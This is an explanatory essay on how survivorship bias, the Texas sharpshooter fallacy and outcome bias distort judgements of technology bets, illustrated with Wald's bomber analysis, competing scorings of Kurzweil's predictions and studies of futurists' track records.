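# Survivorship bias and the Texas sharpshooter fallacy in judging whether bold technological bets were vindicated

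## What it means for a bet to be vindicated, and two ways to misjudge it

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that passed some selection, such as success, and missing those that did not. The Texas sharpshooter fallacy is the error of choosing what counts as a hit after seeing where the shots landed. Both errors distort how people judge bold technological bets in hindsight. A bet here means a forecast, an investment or a research commitment that succeeds only if an uncertain technological outcome occurs, such as a new kind of battery working or households buying robots within ten years. The public usually judges such bets late, when the winners are famous and most of the losers have shut down.

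People who call a bet "vindicated" may mean any of three things:

- the prediction came true;
- the bettor judged the odds well at the time, given what was then knowable;
- the practice of making such bets paid overall, winners and losers together.

A bet can pass on one of these counts and fail on another. Suppose Ann puts $1 million into a start-up with a new engine design. Success would return $10 million, but the evidence at the time supports only a 2% chance of it. The expected value of a bet is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so hers is worth 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. The engine works, as Ann predicted, and she collects her $10 million, but the bet was foolish because she paid $1 million for it. Ben puts $1 million into a chip company with a 30% chance of the same $10 million. His prediction turns out wrong and he loses everything, but the bet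 was sound because its expected value was $3 million. Fifty bets like Ann's would cost $50 million and return about $10 million, while fifty like Ben's would cost the same and return about $150 million.

An investor can also make money while misjudging the odds, or lose it while judging them correctly. Suppose one investor gives each of her bets an even chance, when only one in ten succeeds. If each success returns twenty times the stake, she still doubles her money in the long run. Another investor correctly puts the chance at one in ten but accepts bets that return only five times the stake when they succeed, so he loses half his money in the long run.

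### Losing the misses

If 100 firms each invest $1 in a new technology, and five get back $12 each while the rest get nothing, the multiple (money returned divided by money invested) is 12x for the five survivors. For the whole group it is 0.6x, because the firms invested $100 and got back $60. Someone who studies only the survivors would see a twelvefold return and miss that the group lost 40% of its money.

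The two observers differ over the base rate, which is how often bets succeed among all bets of a given kind. Here it is 5%, so the expected value is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 per unit staked. At a payoff of 12, at least nine of the hundred firms would have to succeed for the group to make a profit. Studying the five winners closely cannot reveal the base rate. If only ten firms had entered and the same five had won, their founders could tell the same stories about hiring and persistence, but the group would have returned six times its stake. Venture capital returns also combine a few large wins with many losses, which is why the count of losers matters so much there.

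The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American officers saw that bombers came home with most of their holes in the fuselage, so they planned to armour it. The mathematician Abraham Wald, of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines had not come home.

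The wartime memoranda are drier. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint, worked through a hypothetical mission of 400 bombers. Of these, 359 return: 240 without a scratch, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumed that enemy fire accounted for every loss and that each hit left a plane with the same chance, q, of flying on. The 68 planes with one hole are then a fraction q of all the planes that took one hit, the 29 with two holes are a fraction q² of those that took two, and so on. Scaled back up, the groups must add to the 160 planes that did not come through untouched:

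68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

This gives a q of about 0.85. Wald next compared each part's share of the holes in returning planes with its share of the exposed area. The engines made up 27% of the area but had 19% of the holes, while the fuselage made up 35% and had 39%. From these differences he calculated that a hit on an engine brought the plane down 39% of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5% of the time.

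The calculation requires knowing how many planes set out and how hits would have spread over a plane if none had been fatal, and the surviving planes could not provide either fact. Wald was explicit about the second. If the returning planes have holes in only one area, either the enemy never hit the rest of the plane or every plane hit there went down, and we can't tell which from the returning planes alone. Similarly, without some outside knowledge of which technology firms entered a market, we can't tell whether a trait that all the winners share helped them succeed or is merely common.

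In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for evidence of the popular story and found very little for its best parts, most of which he classed as "plausible reconstruction". He also wrote that Wald said nothing about what the military should do, which goes slightly too far, since Wald remarked after his last worked example that such results could serve "as guides for locating protective armor". In a postscript, Casselman quoted a later note by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's in the group, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. The reasoning is therefore Wald's own, and Wallis's recollection supports the claim that the military was tempted to armour the wrong parts, but the scene in which Wald corrects the officers has no known source. Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

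### Moving the target

The English logician John Venn told an early version of the Texas sharpshooter story in *Logic of Chance* (1866). A man points to a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre, and says he fired the shot from a hundred yards with an old fowling-piece. He did, but he aimed at the barn door in general and drew the target around the hole afterwards. Venn traced the error to the choice of a class. Any event belongs to many classes, some common and some rare. The man's shot belongs both to the common class "shots that hit the barn door" and to the rare class "shots that hit this exact spot". He makes it seem remarkable by choosing the rare class after he has fired.

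Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter II* gives an older version of the story, attributed to the preacher Jacob ben Wolf Kranz (d. 1804), in which a boy shoots arrows into trees and then draws the targets. Decision Science News' *The Texas sharpshooter story* traces the Texan version to a 1977 paper on Hodgkin's disease by Seymour Grufferman, the earliest academic use that a quick search turned up. Grufferman was objecting to reports of leukaemia clusters, in which investigators would notice two or more cases in a locality and then choose the area and period that made the cluster look tightest.

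Atul Gawande's *New Yorker* article *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* (1999) illustrates the same problem with a calculation by Raymond Richard Neutra, California's chief environmental health investigator. Neutra pointed out that with a registry of eighty kinds of cancer, 2,750 of the state's 5,000 census tracts should show a statistically significant excess of at least one kind by chance alone. This figure fits a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, because the chance of at least one false alarm over eighty cancers is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Similarly, if readers can interpret a vague forecast in eighty ways, at least one interpretation will probably fit whatever happened.

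Choosing a category after seeing the results can also distort a base rate. Suppose someone looks back at the 100 firms and notices that all five winners had founders with a background in physics, as did fifteen of the losers. Among firms with physicist founders, the success rate is 25% and the average multiple is 3x, so the losing technology now looks like a good investment for anyone who knew to pick those founders. Physicists may really be better at it, but testing that would take a new set of firms, because the category was chosen to fit these five winners.

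Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* distinguishes the Texan from an archer in Cicero, who shoots at a mark all day and naturally hits it now and then. The archer keeps the same target but impresses people by shooting many arrows and letting them forget the misses, which is survivorship bias. The Texan needs only one shot, because he moves the target to where the bullet hit. A judge has to count all the arrows to catch the archer, and has to know what was on the wall before the shot to catch the Texan.

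Each error can occur alone. Someone who judges leaving university to start a software company by Mark Zuckerberg's success overlooks the people who left, founded a company and then closed it. This is survivorship bias alone, because the criterion for success, whether the company grew large, stays fixed. In another case, a firm might promise in 2010 to fly paying passengers in electric aircraft by 2020 and never do so, but sell its batteries successfully to bus makers. If its founder later calls the whole venture a successful bet on batteries, the founder commits the Texas sharpshooter fallacy by changing the criterion for success after seeing the results. Survivorship bias plays no part, because there was only one bet and so no failed bets were left out.

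Technology commentators often make both errors when they look back on their predictions. A writer who made sixty predictions over twenty years quotes three of them. One of the three, that people would soon "carry their offices with them", now reads as a forecast of the smartphone, although at the time it could as well have meant a lighter laptop. Leaving out the other fifty-seven predictions is survivorship bias, and deciding afterwards that the vague one referred to the smartphone is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

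### Judging a decision by its result

Someone who counts every failed bet and keeps the criterion for success fixed can still misjudge a bet through outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments with undergraduates, using medical decisions and monetary gambles. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when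 the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the 8% risk and every other fact about the choice were the same.

Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and lower in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect.

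In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online rather than twenty students, and showed each person only one ending. Ratings of the physician's or the patient's decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between success and failure, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology. The difference in the original cases was 0.21 to 0.53, but the change in design makes a strict comparison difficult. Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias, with a difference of 0.64 standard deviations and a wide margin of error.

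Hindsight bias differs from outcome bias in that it concerns probabilities, though the same person can have both. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a story ended overestimate how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who did not know. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities outright to keep this effect out of their results. When a start-up succeeds, a person with hindsight bias thinks its success was likely all along, while a person with outcome bias may accept that the chance was one in twenty and still call the investment wise because it won.

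Ignoring outcomes altogether would be an overcorrection. Baron and Hershey gave two circumstances in which outcomes are fair evidence of how good a decision was. First, the decision-maker may have known things that the judge does not, so a success makes it more likely that she had good reasons. Second, when many similar decisions have been made, the judge can estimate the odds from their results, just as one can estimate the proportion of red cards in an unknown deck by drawing from it. Both circumstances are common in technology, where investors see private data and engineers try the same approach many times. A successful bet therefore earns the bettor some credit, but less if luck could easily have produced it.

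A judge can take the questions in this order:

1. Fix the claim. Find what the bettor said or did before the outcome, with its date and its terms, and decide which sense of "vindicated" is in dispute.
2. Find the losers. Start from a sampling frame, a list of cases whose rule of entry does not depend on how they turned out, and work out the base rate.
3. Weigh the single hit. Ask how probable it was that someone would score it by luck, given how many people were betting.
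4. Add up the portfolio. Set all the returns against all the stakes, including those of the bets that failed.
5. Compare the total with a random benchmark, the spread of results that chance picks from the same opportunities would have produced.
6. For public research and philanthropy, estimate the counterfactual: what would have happened had nobody made the bet.

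## Fixing what was claimed before scoring it

In a talk in February 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that "By 2010 computers will disappear". He said they would be small enough to vanish into clothing and surroundings, and would write images directly onto the retina. In 2010 people still had computers on their desks, so the forecast failed if taken literally, but many people also carried smartphones, and a generous reader could call that a hit. The science journalist John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that the BlackBerry smartphone and the Treo came out in 2002, so if smartphones count, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil gave the talk. On that looser reading, the forecast amounted to little more than a prediction that phones would get better and more popular.

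A judge can avoid most such disputes by settling what the forecast meant before looking at what happened:

1. Recover the original wording and its date. A paraphrase from after the outcome is no substitute.
2. Split the wording into claims that could be true or false separately.
3. For each claim, write down the event, the date, the place or scale, and the forecaster's confidence. Where the forecaster gave no date or probability, write "none" and don't supply one.
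4. Write the scoring rule before looking up results, including how late is too late and what earns partial credit.
5. Have several people score the claims independently, without seeing each other's answers or the forecaster's own.
6. Record how hard each claim was at the time, using sources from that time.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked the whole sentence correct, citing iPods worn on blouses, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Rennie remarked that nobody would have disagreed had the sentence stopped at sizes and shapes. Splitting the sentence lets a scorer judge the more doubtful claim, about clothing and jewelry, separately. The event is a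 computer built into a garment or ornament, the date is 2009, and the place is presumably the United States. The jacket doesn't count under this definition, because a phone carried in a pocket isn't built into the garment. The scorer also has to turn "commonly" into a number, such as one adult in four owning such an item. Kurzweil attached no probability, so nobody can test his calibration, meaning whether events he gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

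Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also inflate a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer who scored the book marked the first claim false and the second true. The forecast therefore gets half marks, even though the change it predicted didn't happen, because Kurzweil added that local roads would mostly stay as they were.

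Claims can also be right or wrong together. A commenter on the volunteers' results observed that one could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all would be right or nearly all would be wrong. A scorer should therefore group the claims that depend on one trend and report the number of groups as well as the number of claims.

### How loose targets produce hits

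Vague forecasts produce hits in the same way that testing for eighty kinds of cancer produces false alarms. If a forecast allows k readings, and each has an independent chance p of matching something that happens, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent reading of a forecast has a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five readings, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. A writer with no foresight who publishes twenty forecasts, each with ten such readings, can expect about thirteen hits if any reading counts, but two if one reading of each forecast is fixed in advance.

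Real readings overlap, which makes the effect smaller. If all ten readings of a forecast came true or failed together, the chance of a hit would still be 10%. Most vague forecasts fall between 10% and 65%. The formula also assumes that the judge accepts any reading that comes true. If the judge picks one reading before checking, k is 1, however vague the wording.

Stuart Armstrong, who organised the volunteer scoring of Kurzweil's book, wrote instructions meant to keep k low, which appear in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). His example was the forecast "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it seems to refer to the World Trade Center, but it would fit the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers* equally well. Armstrong told his raters to ask whether a person who believed the forecast in 1999 could have made a profit from it. If nobody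 at the time could have known what it meant, it did not count as correct. He also told them to decide for themselves what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt.

The claim that the architect and designer Buckminster Fuller foresaw Bitcoin fails this test. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, traced it to an interview in which Fuller predicted a "realistic accounting system" for wealth. Fuller reasoned that wealth is really energy, and because energy cannot be destroyed, wealth would no longer deteriorate or get lost. He also argued that people learn from every experiment, so wealth could only grow and the whole world would become successful. Bitcoin's admirers keep only the link between wealth and energy, and they count it as a prediction of Bitcoin because computers use electricity to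 produce new bitcoins.

As Luu noted, people who repeat the story that Fuller predicted Bitcoin usually haven't listened to the whole interview, and Bitcoin is very different from the system he described. A bitcoin can lose most of its value in a year, and the electricity used to produce it can't be recovered. Fuller gave no date and no mechanism. If carbon trading or a currency backed by electricity had become famous instead, people would have called the same passage a prediction of that. His admirers also don't mention that he predicted in the interview that people would travel by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies.

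### Six scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil's forecasts are unusually well suited to scoring because he published many of them with a year attached. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the forecasts for 2009 looked wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Together these make 102 out of 108, or 94%. In October he published a full report listing 147 predictions from the same book. He rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make 127 out of 147, or the widely quoted 86%. His score for the same book and deadline had fallen by eight points within the year.

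Armstrong divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to score them. Eighteen people signed up and nine returned scores. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that even those who stopped early had scored a random sample. The nine gave 531 verdicts on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that 42% of the verdicts were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. Giving each rater equal weight, so that those who scored the most statements did not dominate, made very little difference.

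A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose statements from a shared list and add second opinions. Their ratings were harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, and 34 people returned more than 3,000 verdicts on 105 statements. About half the verdicts were plainly false, and about a quarter were true or weakly true. The raters often disagreed. The standard deviation of their marks averaged 0.97 per statement, where 0 would mean full agreement and 2 an even split between the two extremes. They were unanimous on only five statements, all marked false.

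Luu found the lowest score of all, 7%, on a different list.

| Scorer | Statements | Counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | correct or "essentially correct" | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147, for 2009 | correct or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | true or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same 172 | true or weakly true | 30% |
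| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | true or weakly true | about a quarter |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions | true as written | 7% |

The choice of list matters most for Luu's figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had quoted the 86% in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu scored that list as it stood when the article appeared. But the 86% came from Kurzweil's own list of 147 forecasts for a single year. Wikipedia's editors probably prefer striking forecasts to ones like "portable computers will be lighter", which would lower the score. Luu's 7% is therefore a good reason not to apply the 86% to the Wikipedia list, but we can't tell from it which of Kurzweil's 147 verdicts were wrong.

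Partial credit can change a score substantially. State of AI Report, an annual review of artificial intelligence, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own forecasts. Its score is 48% if partial hits earn nothing, 57% if they earn half a point each, and 67% if they earn full credit. Luu ran a similar comparison on nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on the wording, and between 7 and 8 if he got credit for being right about the direction of change. Luu objects to adding "weakly true" to "true" in Armstrong's results, because a statement that is only weakly true is false as written. This seems too strict for a statement that contains several claims, one of which failed, but scoring each claim separately would remove most of the need for partial grades.

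Partial credit explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' 42% for the same book. Without the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts, his score is still 78%. Armstrong's 25 additional statements can't explain the rest. Even if they were all false and all of Kurzweil's verdicts on the others stood, he would have 127 right out of 172, or 74%. Lateness can't explain much either, since Armstrong counted anything that came true by the end of 2011, and Kurzweil expected his 12 late forecasts to come true within about two years. Most of the gap must come from how the two sides read the words, or from what they knew about the technology of the day.

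Kurzweil's comments on his verdicts give a good idea of how he read them:

- He had written that most portable computers would have no keyboards. He marked this correct by counting music players, cameras and game players as portable computers.
- He had written that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct, after counting the printer on the desk and treating each core of a processor as a computer.
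- He had written that dictation software would produce the majority of text. He marked this partially correct because dictation apps had become popular on phones in December 2009, while conceding that they did not produce the majority.
- He had written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He called this true because makers of image sensors and some other parts stacked their circuits vertically. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to reach about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, only by 2015.

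In each case, Kurzweil chose a reading that helped him after 2009. Other people who grade themselves also get high marks. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Hines reported that a review of his own forecasts from the 1990s found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, and he judged Kurzweil's self-assessment "essentially sound". Hines and Kurzweil may both be good forecasters, but their scores can't establish that, because each wrote, interpreted and marked his own forecasts.

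Kurzweil has replied to his critics several times, mainly to complain that they pick out his failures. In his reply to Newsweek, included in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil responds to Newsweek*, he objected that the magazine had listed only three of his accurate forecasts and a larger number of "false" ones. In 2012 Alex Knapp of Forbes found that most of the forecasts for 2009 were wrong. The New Atlantis picked out its favourite from Knapp's list, the forecast that advances in computing would have brought continued economic expansion by 2009, a year of deep recession. In 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he answered that Knapp's headline was "blatantly inaccurate" because Kurzweil's book contained 147 predictions.

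This complaint is right in principle, because a critic who selects the misses makes the same mistake as an admirer who selects the hits. But it doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose raters worked through the forecasts in random order.

Kurzweil also argued that critics misunderstood his wording or didn't know what was already on sale. This could well be true of some volunteers, who had no particular expertise in wearable displays or chip packaging. One commenter on Armstrong's results proposed showing raters Kurzweil's arguments after they had scored a statement and counting how many changed their minds. If many did, ignorance would explain much of the gap between their scores and his. Until someone tries this, the volunteers' scores are better evidence than Kurzweil's, but the two groups' scores differ by 12 points, so they give only a rough measure of his record for 2009.

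None of these percentages measures how hard the forecasts were. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance, since a detailed forecast can be false in more ways than it can be true, but he admitted he had no decent way to establish a base rate. He had good reason to tell his raters not to penalize trivial forecasts, because hindsight makes hard forecasts look obvious.

Evidence from the time is a better guide to how difficult a forecast was. Kurzweil has received much praise for writing in 1990 that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. About 2 million people had internet access that year, compared with 124 million in 2000. But Rennie found a 1987 *New York Times* article reporting that the French already used almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. The government had begun giving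 out the terminals in 1981. Kurzweil was right, but his forecast would not have surprised an informed reader in 1990. A record of what such readers expected would be better still. One reader of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* recalled marking in the margins, in high school, which of its forecasts seemed likely. A few hundred copies marked this way would give a fair measure of difficulty.

### Right about the event and wrong about the date

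Kurzweil's remaining defence is that his forecast was only a few years out. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations per second, by 2009, which one critic called "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil answered that IBM was building such a machine, Sequoia, for 2012. By his own account, Sequoia would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer then running. The forecast was therefore about three years too early and about eight times too high, and each side quoted the figure that supported its case.

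Many people have been early in the same way and lost out. Gwern Branwen, in *Timing Technology*, argues that technologists often foresee what will come but not when, so others get the reward. His main case is the MIT Media Lab, as Stewart Brand described it in a 1988 book. Its researchers expected much of what became ordinary in later decades, including broadband and powerful pocket computers, but few of the people in the book became rich. General Magic, a company of the same period, also envisioned a networked world of small touchscreen devices, but Apple and Google, which entered the market much later, made most of the money from smartphones. Investors in Pets.com believed that Americans would buy pet food online, and lost nearly everything when its shares fell to about zero. Chewy, which sells mainly pet food online, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021.

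Branwen gives several reasons why it is so much harder to predict when something will happen than what will happen. A product may depend on parts that its inventors can't make cheaper by themselves. Virtual reality headsets, for example, needed small, sharp, cheap screens, which came only after manufacturers had made smartphones by the billion. Researchers know about such obstacles but have little reason to say that their field should stop work for twenty years.

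Waiting is dangerous for a founder too, because others keep trying, and whoever launches just as the parts become good enough may take the whole market. An investor usually can't buy a share in an idea either. Someone who knew in 2000 that a social network would make its founder $10 billion by 2010 could not have bought shares in Facebook, which did not exist yet. Branwen thinks these failures are useful to society, since somebody has to keep checking whether an idea has become workable.

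His examples don't all fit the argument equally well. Branwen blames the 1990s collapse of Iridium, the satellite telephone network, on "bizarrely self-sabotaging decisions" by Motorola, the company behind it, rather than on bad timing. Iridium found its market once Motorola was no longer involved, and it began launching a second set of satellites in 2017. In the case of the headset company Oculus, the enthusiasts were late. Branwen quotes its founder, Palmer Luckey, saying that someone could have built its first headset for about $500 in 2008 but nobody was paying attention.

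A larger problem is that Branwen chose technologies that eventually arrived, so his sample omits ideas from the 1980s that never materialized. He also judged the Media Lab's forecasts "remarkably accurate" based on Brand's book, without counting hits and misses. He shows convincingly that people can be right and still lose their money, but we can't tell from his cases how often visionaries are right.

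Kurzweil uses a bet to argue that a forecast that comes true late should get credit. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then have won the money, but asks whose view of the future would have been right, since Kapor, according to Kurzweil, thought such a machine was centuries away if it was possible at all.

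The argument has some merit. If one person expects a technology within thirty years and another expects it never, its arrival after thirty-four years counts much more against the second person's prediction. But a judge should hold Kapor to his own words too. The bet commits him only to "not by 2029", and Kurzweil's summary of Kapor's views is no more reliable than an opponent's summary of Kurzweil's views.

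Kurzweil's format forced him to assign every development to a round year, so Armstrong allowed two extra years.

One argument against crediting forecasts that come true late is that the date is often the valuable part. Kurzweil himself says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, even when their inventors get them to work. Rennie replied that anyone who had planned a business around Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or widespread speech translation could be in trouble.

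Leaving out a deadline also makes a forecast easier to fulfil, by the same formula as vague wording. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, a forecast that names the exact year has a 10% chance of success. A forecast that allows ten years has a 65% chance, and one that allows thirty has a 96% chance. Many technological forecasts stay true once they come true, so without a cutoff date for scoring, a forecaster's score can rise but hardly fall.

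A late event may also have a different cause. Kurzweil forecast that most teaching would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 and briefly true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed raters to ignore the pandemic. One commenter added that the forecast would have failed even with a later date, because Kurzweil had described normal conditions, not an emergency.

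The fairest rule is to score the event and the date separately. Before checking results, the judge sets a final year for the event and decides how many years off the date can be and still count as right. The event earns credit only if it happened, as described, by the final year. The judge reports the date's score with the size of the error and the length of the forecast, since an error of three years matters more in a five-year forecast than in a thirty-year one. With a final year of 2019 and an allowance of two years, Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast passes on the event but fails on the date, which was off by three years in a forecast of about ten years.

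The deadline for an investment is usually the date the money runs out, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Pets.com's backers were right that Americans would buy pet food online in large quantities, but wrong about the timing, because the company closed long before the business became profitable for anyone. Someone who wants to know whether online pet shops were a sensible idea can ignore the timing, but an investor deciding whether to trust the same people with another start-up needs to consider it too.

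## Finding the forecasts that failed

The economist Tyler Cowen wants to know how well past thinkers predicted the distant future when people make claims about it now. He warns against picking thinkers who are "famous because they got some big things right". Popular articles often do that. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits science-fiction authors with a "formidable track record", citing Arthur C. Clarke's vision of the iPad, Isaac Asimov's of online education and Douglas Adams's of ebooks. It also credits Ray Bradbury with predicting that people would reach Mars, although only robots have.

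Calculating a forecaster's hit rate requires the failed forecasts as well as the successful ones. Robert Heinlein, a novelist of the same generation, wrote once that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that medicine would have conquered it. The first forecast was right, so an admirer can quote it and leave out the second, while a critic can do the reverse. Someone who collects everything Heinlein wrote will find both and give him one out of two.

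To meet Cowen's condition, a judge needs a sampling frame. The judge writes down the rule for including forecasts before looking at any results, collects every forecast that meets it, and counts those that drop out. It helps if one person extracts the forecasts and another scores them, because someone who does both may pass over a sentence that would spoil the result.

### Where the list comes from

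The simplest frame is every forecast in one book. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright used one list from *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Because they printed the list themselves, nobody could later drop the failures. The book became famous and established Kahn as a futurist decades before anyone could check its forecasts, so its fame didn't depend on their accuracy.

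Scoring a single book still tests only what one or two people thought at one moment, and it leaves out forgotten books. The result also depends on which pages are scored. Kahn and Wiener also printed 25 "less likely but important possibilities" and ten radical ones that they did not expect by 2000. Scoring all three lists, rather than just the first, would show whether they could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones.

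Another choice is to score all the forecasts by authors who are famous for something else. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, took up Cowen's challenge this way in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He vaguely remembered that people spoke of the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase, and took the three names that came up: Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He then asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score the predictions in their nonfiction, which was not what had made them famous. Arb found digital copies of about a third of the nonfiction, in 475 files.

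Fame for fiction may depend partly on foresight, though. A commenter on Karnofsky's post suggested that a science-fiction writer whose imagined future soon looks ridiculous is unlikely to become a classic, and gave C. S. Lewis's space trilogy as an example. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist in his lifetime. The search for digital copies could introduce a similar bias if books that aged badly are less likely to be digitized. Nobody has measured either effect, but Heinlein's poor results suggest that bad forecasters can still become famous novelists.

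Dan Luu, the programmer who scored Kurzweil at 7%, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, so he could not choose forecasters he already thought good or bad. But people get onto such a list by making sweeping claims in public, so it leaves out the engineers and officials who make forecasts as part of an ordinary job. Luu also left out six of the 14 people on the list, some because he could find no predictions to score. Only three of the remaining eight had made enough checkable predictions for a meaningful percentage.

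With public registers of predictions, such as the websites PredictionBook and Metaculus, a judge doesn't have to search old books for forecasts. Users record a forecast before the outcome, usually with a date and a probability, so the judge can test their calibration as well as their hit rate. However, the registers are young, and users mostly choose questions that interest them and can be settled clearly. Karnofsky cited an analysis of both sites that looked separately at forecasts five or more years ahead, but he found it hard to tell from the analysis whether the users had done well.

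A register of long-range forecasts can also mislead while many of the forecasts are still open. Suppose users enter 100 forecasts, each saying that some technology will arrive within twenty years, and 30 will come true, spread evenly over the period. After ten years, 15 have come true and none can have failed yet, so every settled forecast is a hit, even though the true hit rate is 30%. The judge can avoid this error by scoring only forecasts whose deadline has passed, regardless of when they were settled.

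The psychologist Philip Tetlock also had to wait to check forecasts. He asked experts questions about politics and economics with horizons of up to 25 years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when Tetlock published his results in 2005.

All four frames begin with forecasts, so they miss the inventions that nobody forecast. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a post about how well past futurists did, thought that missing antibiotics, home computers and the web entirely was worse than overestimating something else. Another reader replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third answered that magazines printed so much varied science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention. To measure what forecasters overlooked,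 a judge would have to list important inventions, then search for each in a fixed set of older forecasts.

### How many came true

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts independently. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

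Averaging the ratings affects which forecasts pass. If six judges rate a forecast 2, "Okay", and two rate it 3, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails, although three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. If four judges rate it 1 and four rate it 3, it passes with exactly 2, although half the panel thought it had not happened yet. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, so a different rule could have moved the total by several points.

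The results varied much more between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found about 80% accuracy in computers and communication, but 50% or less in each of the other eight. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Someone who knew only the forecasts about computers would have trusted Kahn and Wiener far too much on medicine or defence.

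Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found similar differences in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine forecast attributes they compared, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the data did not explain why.

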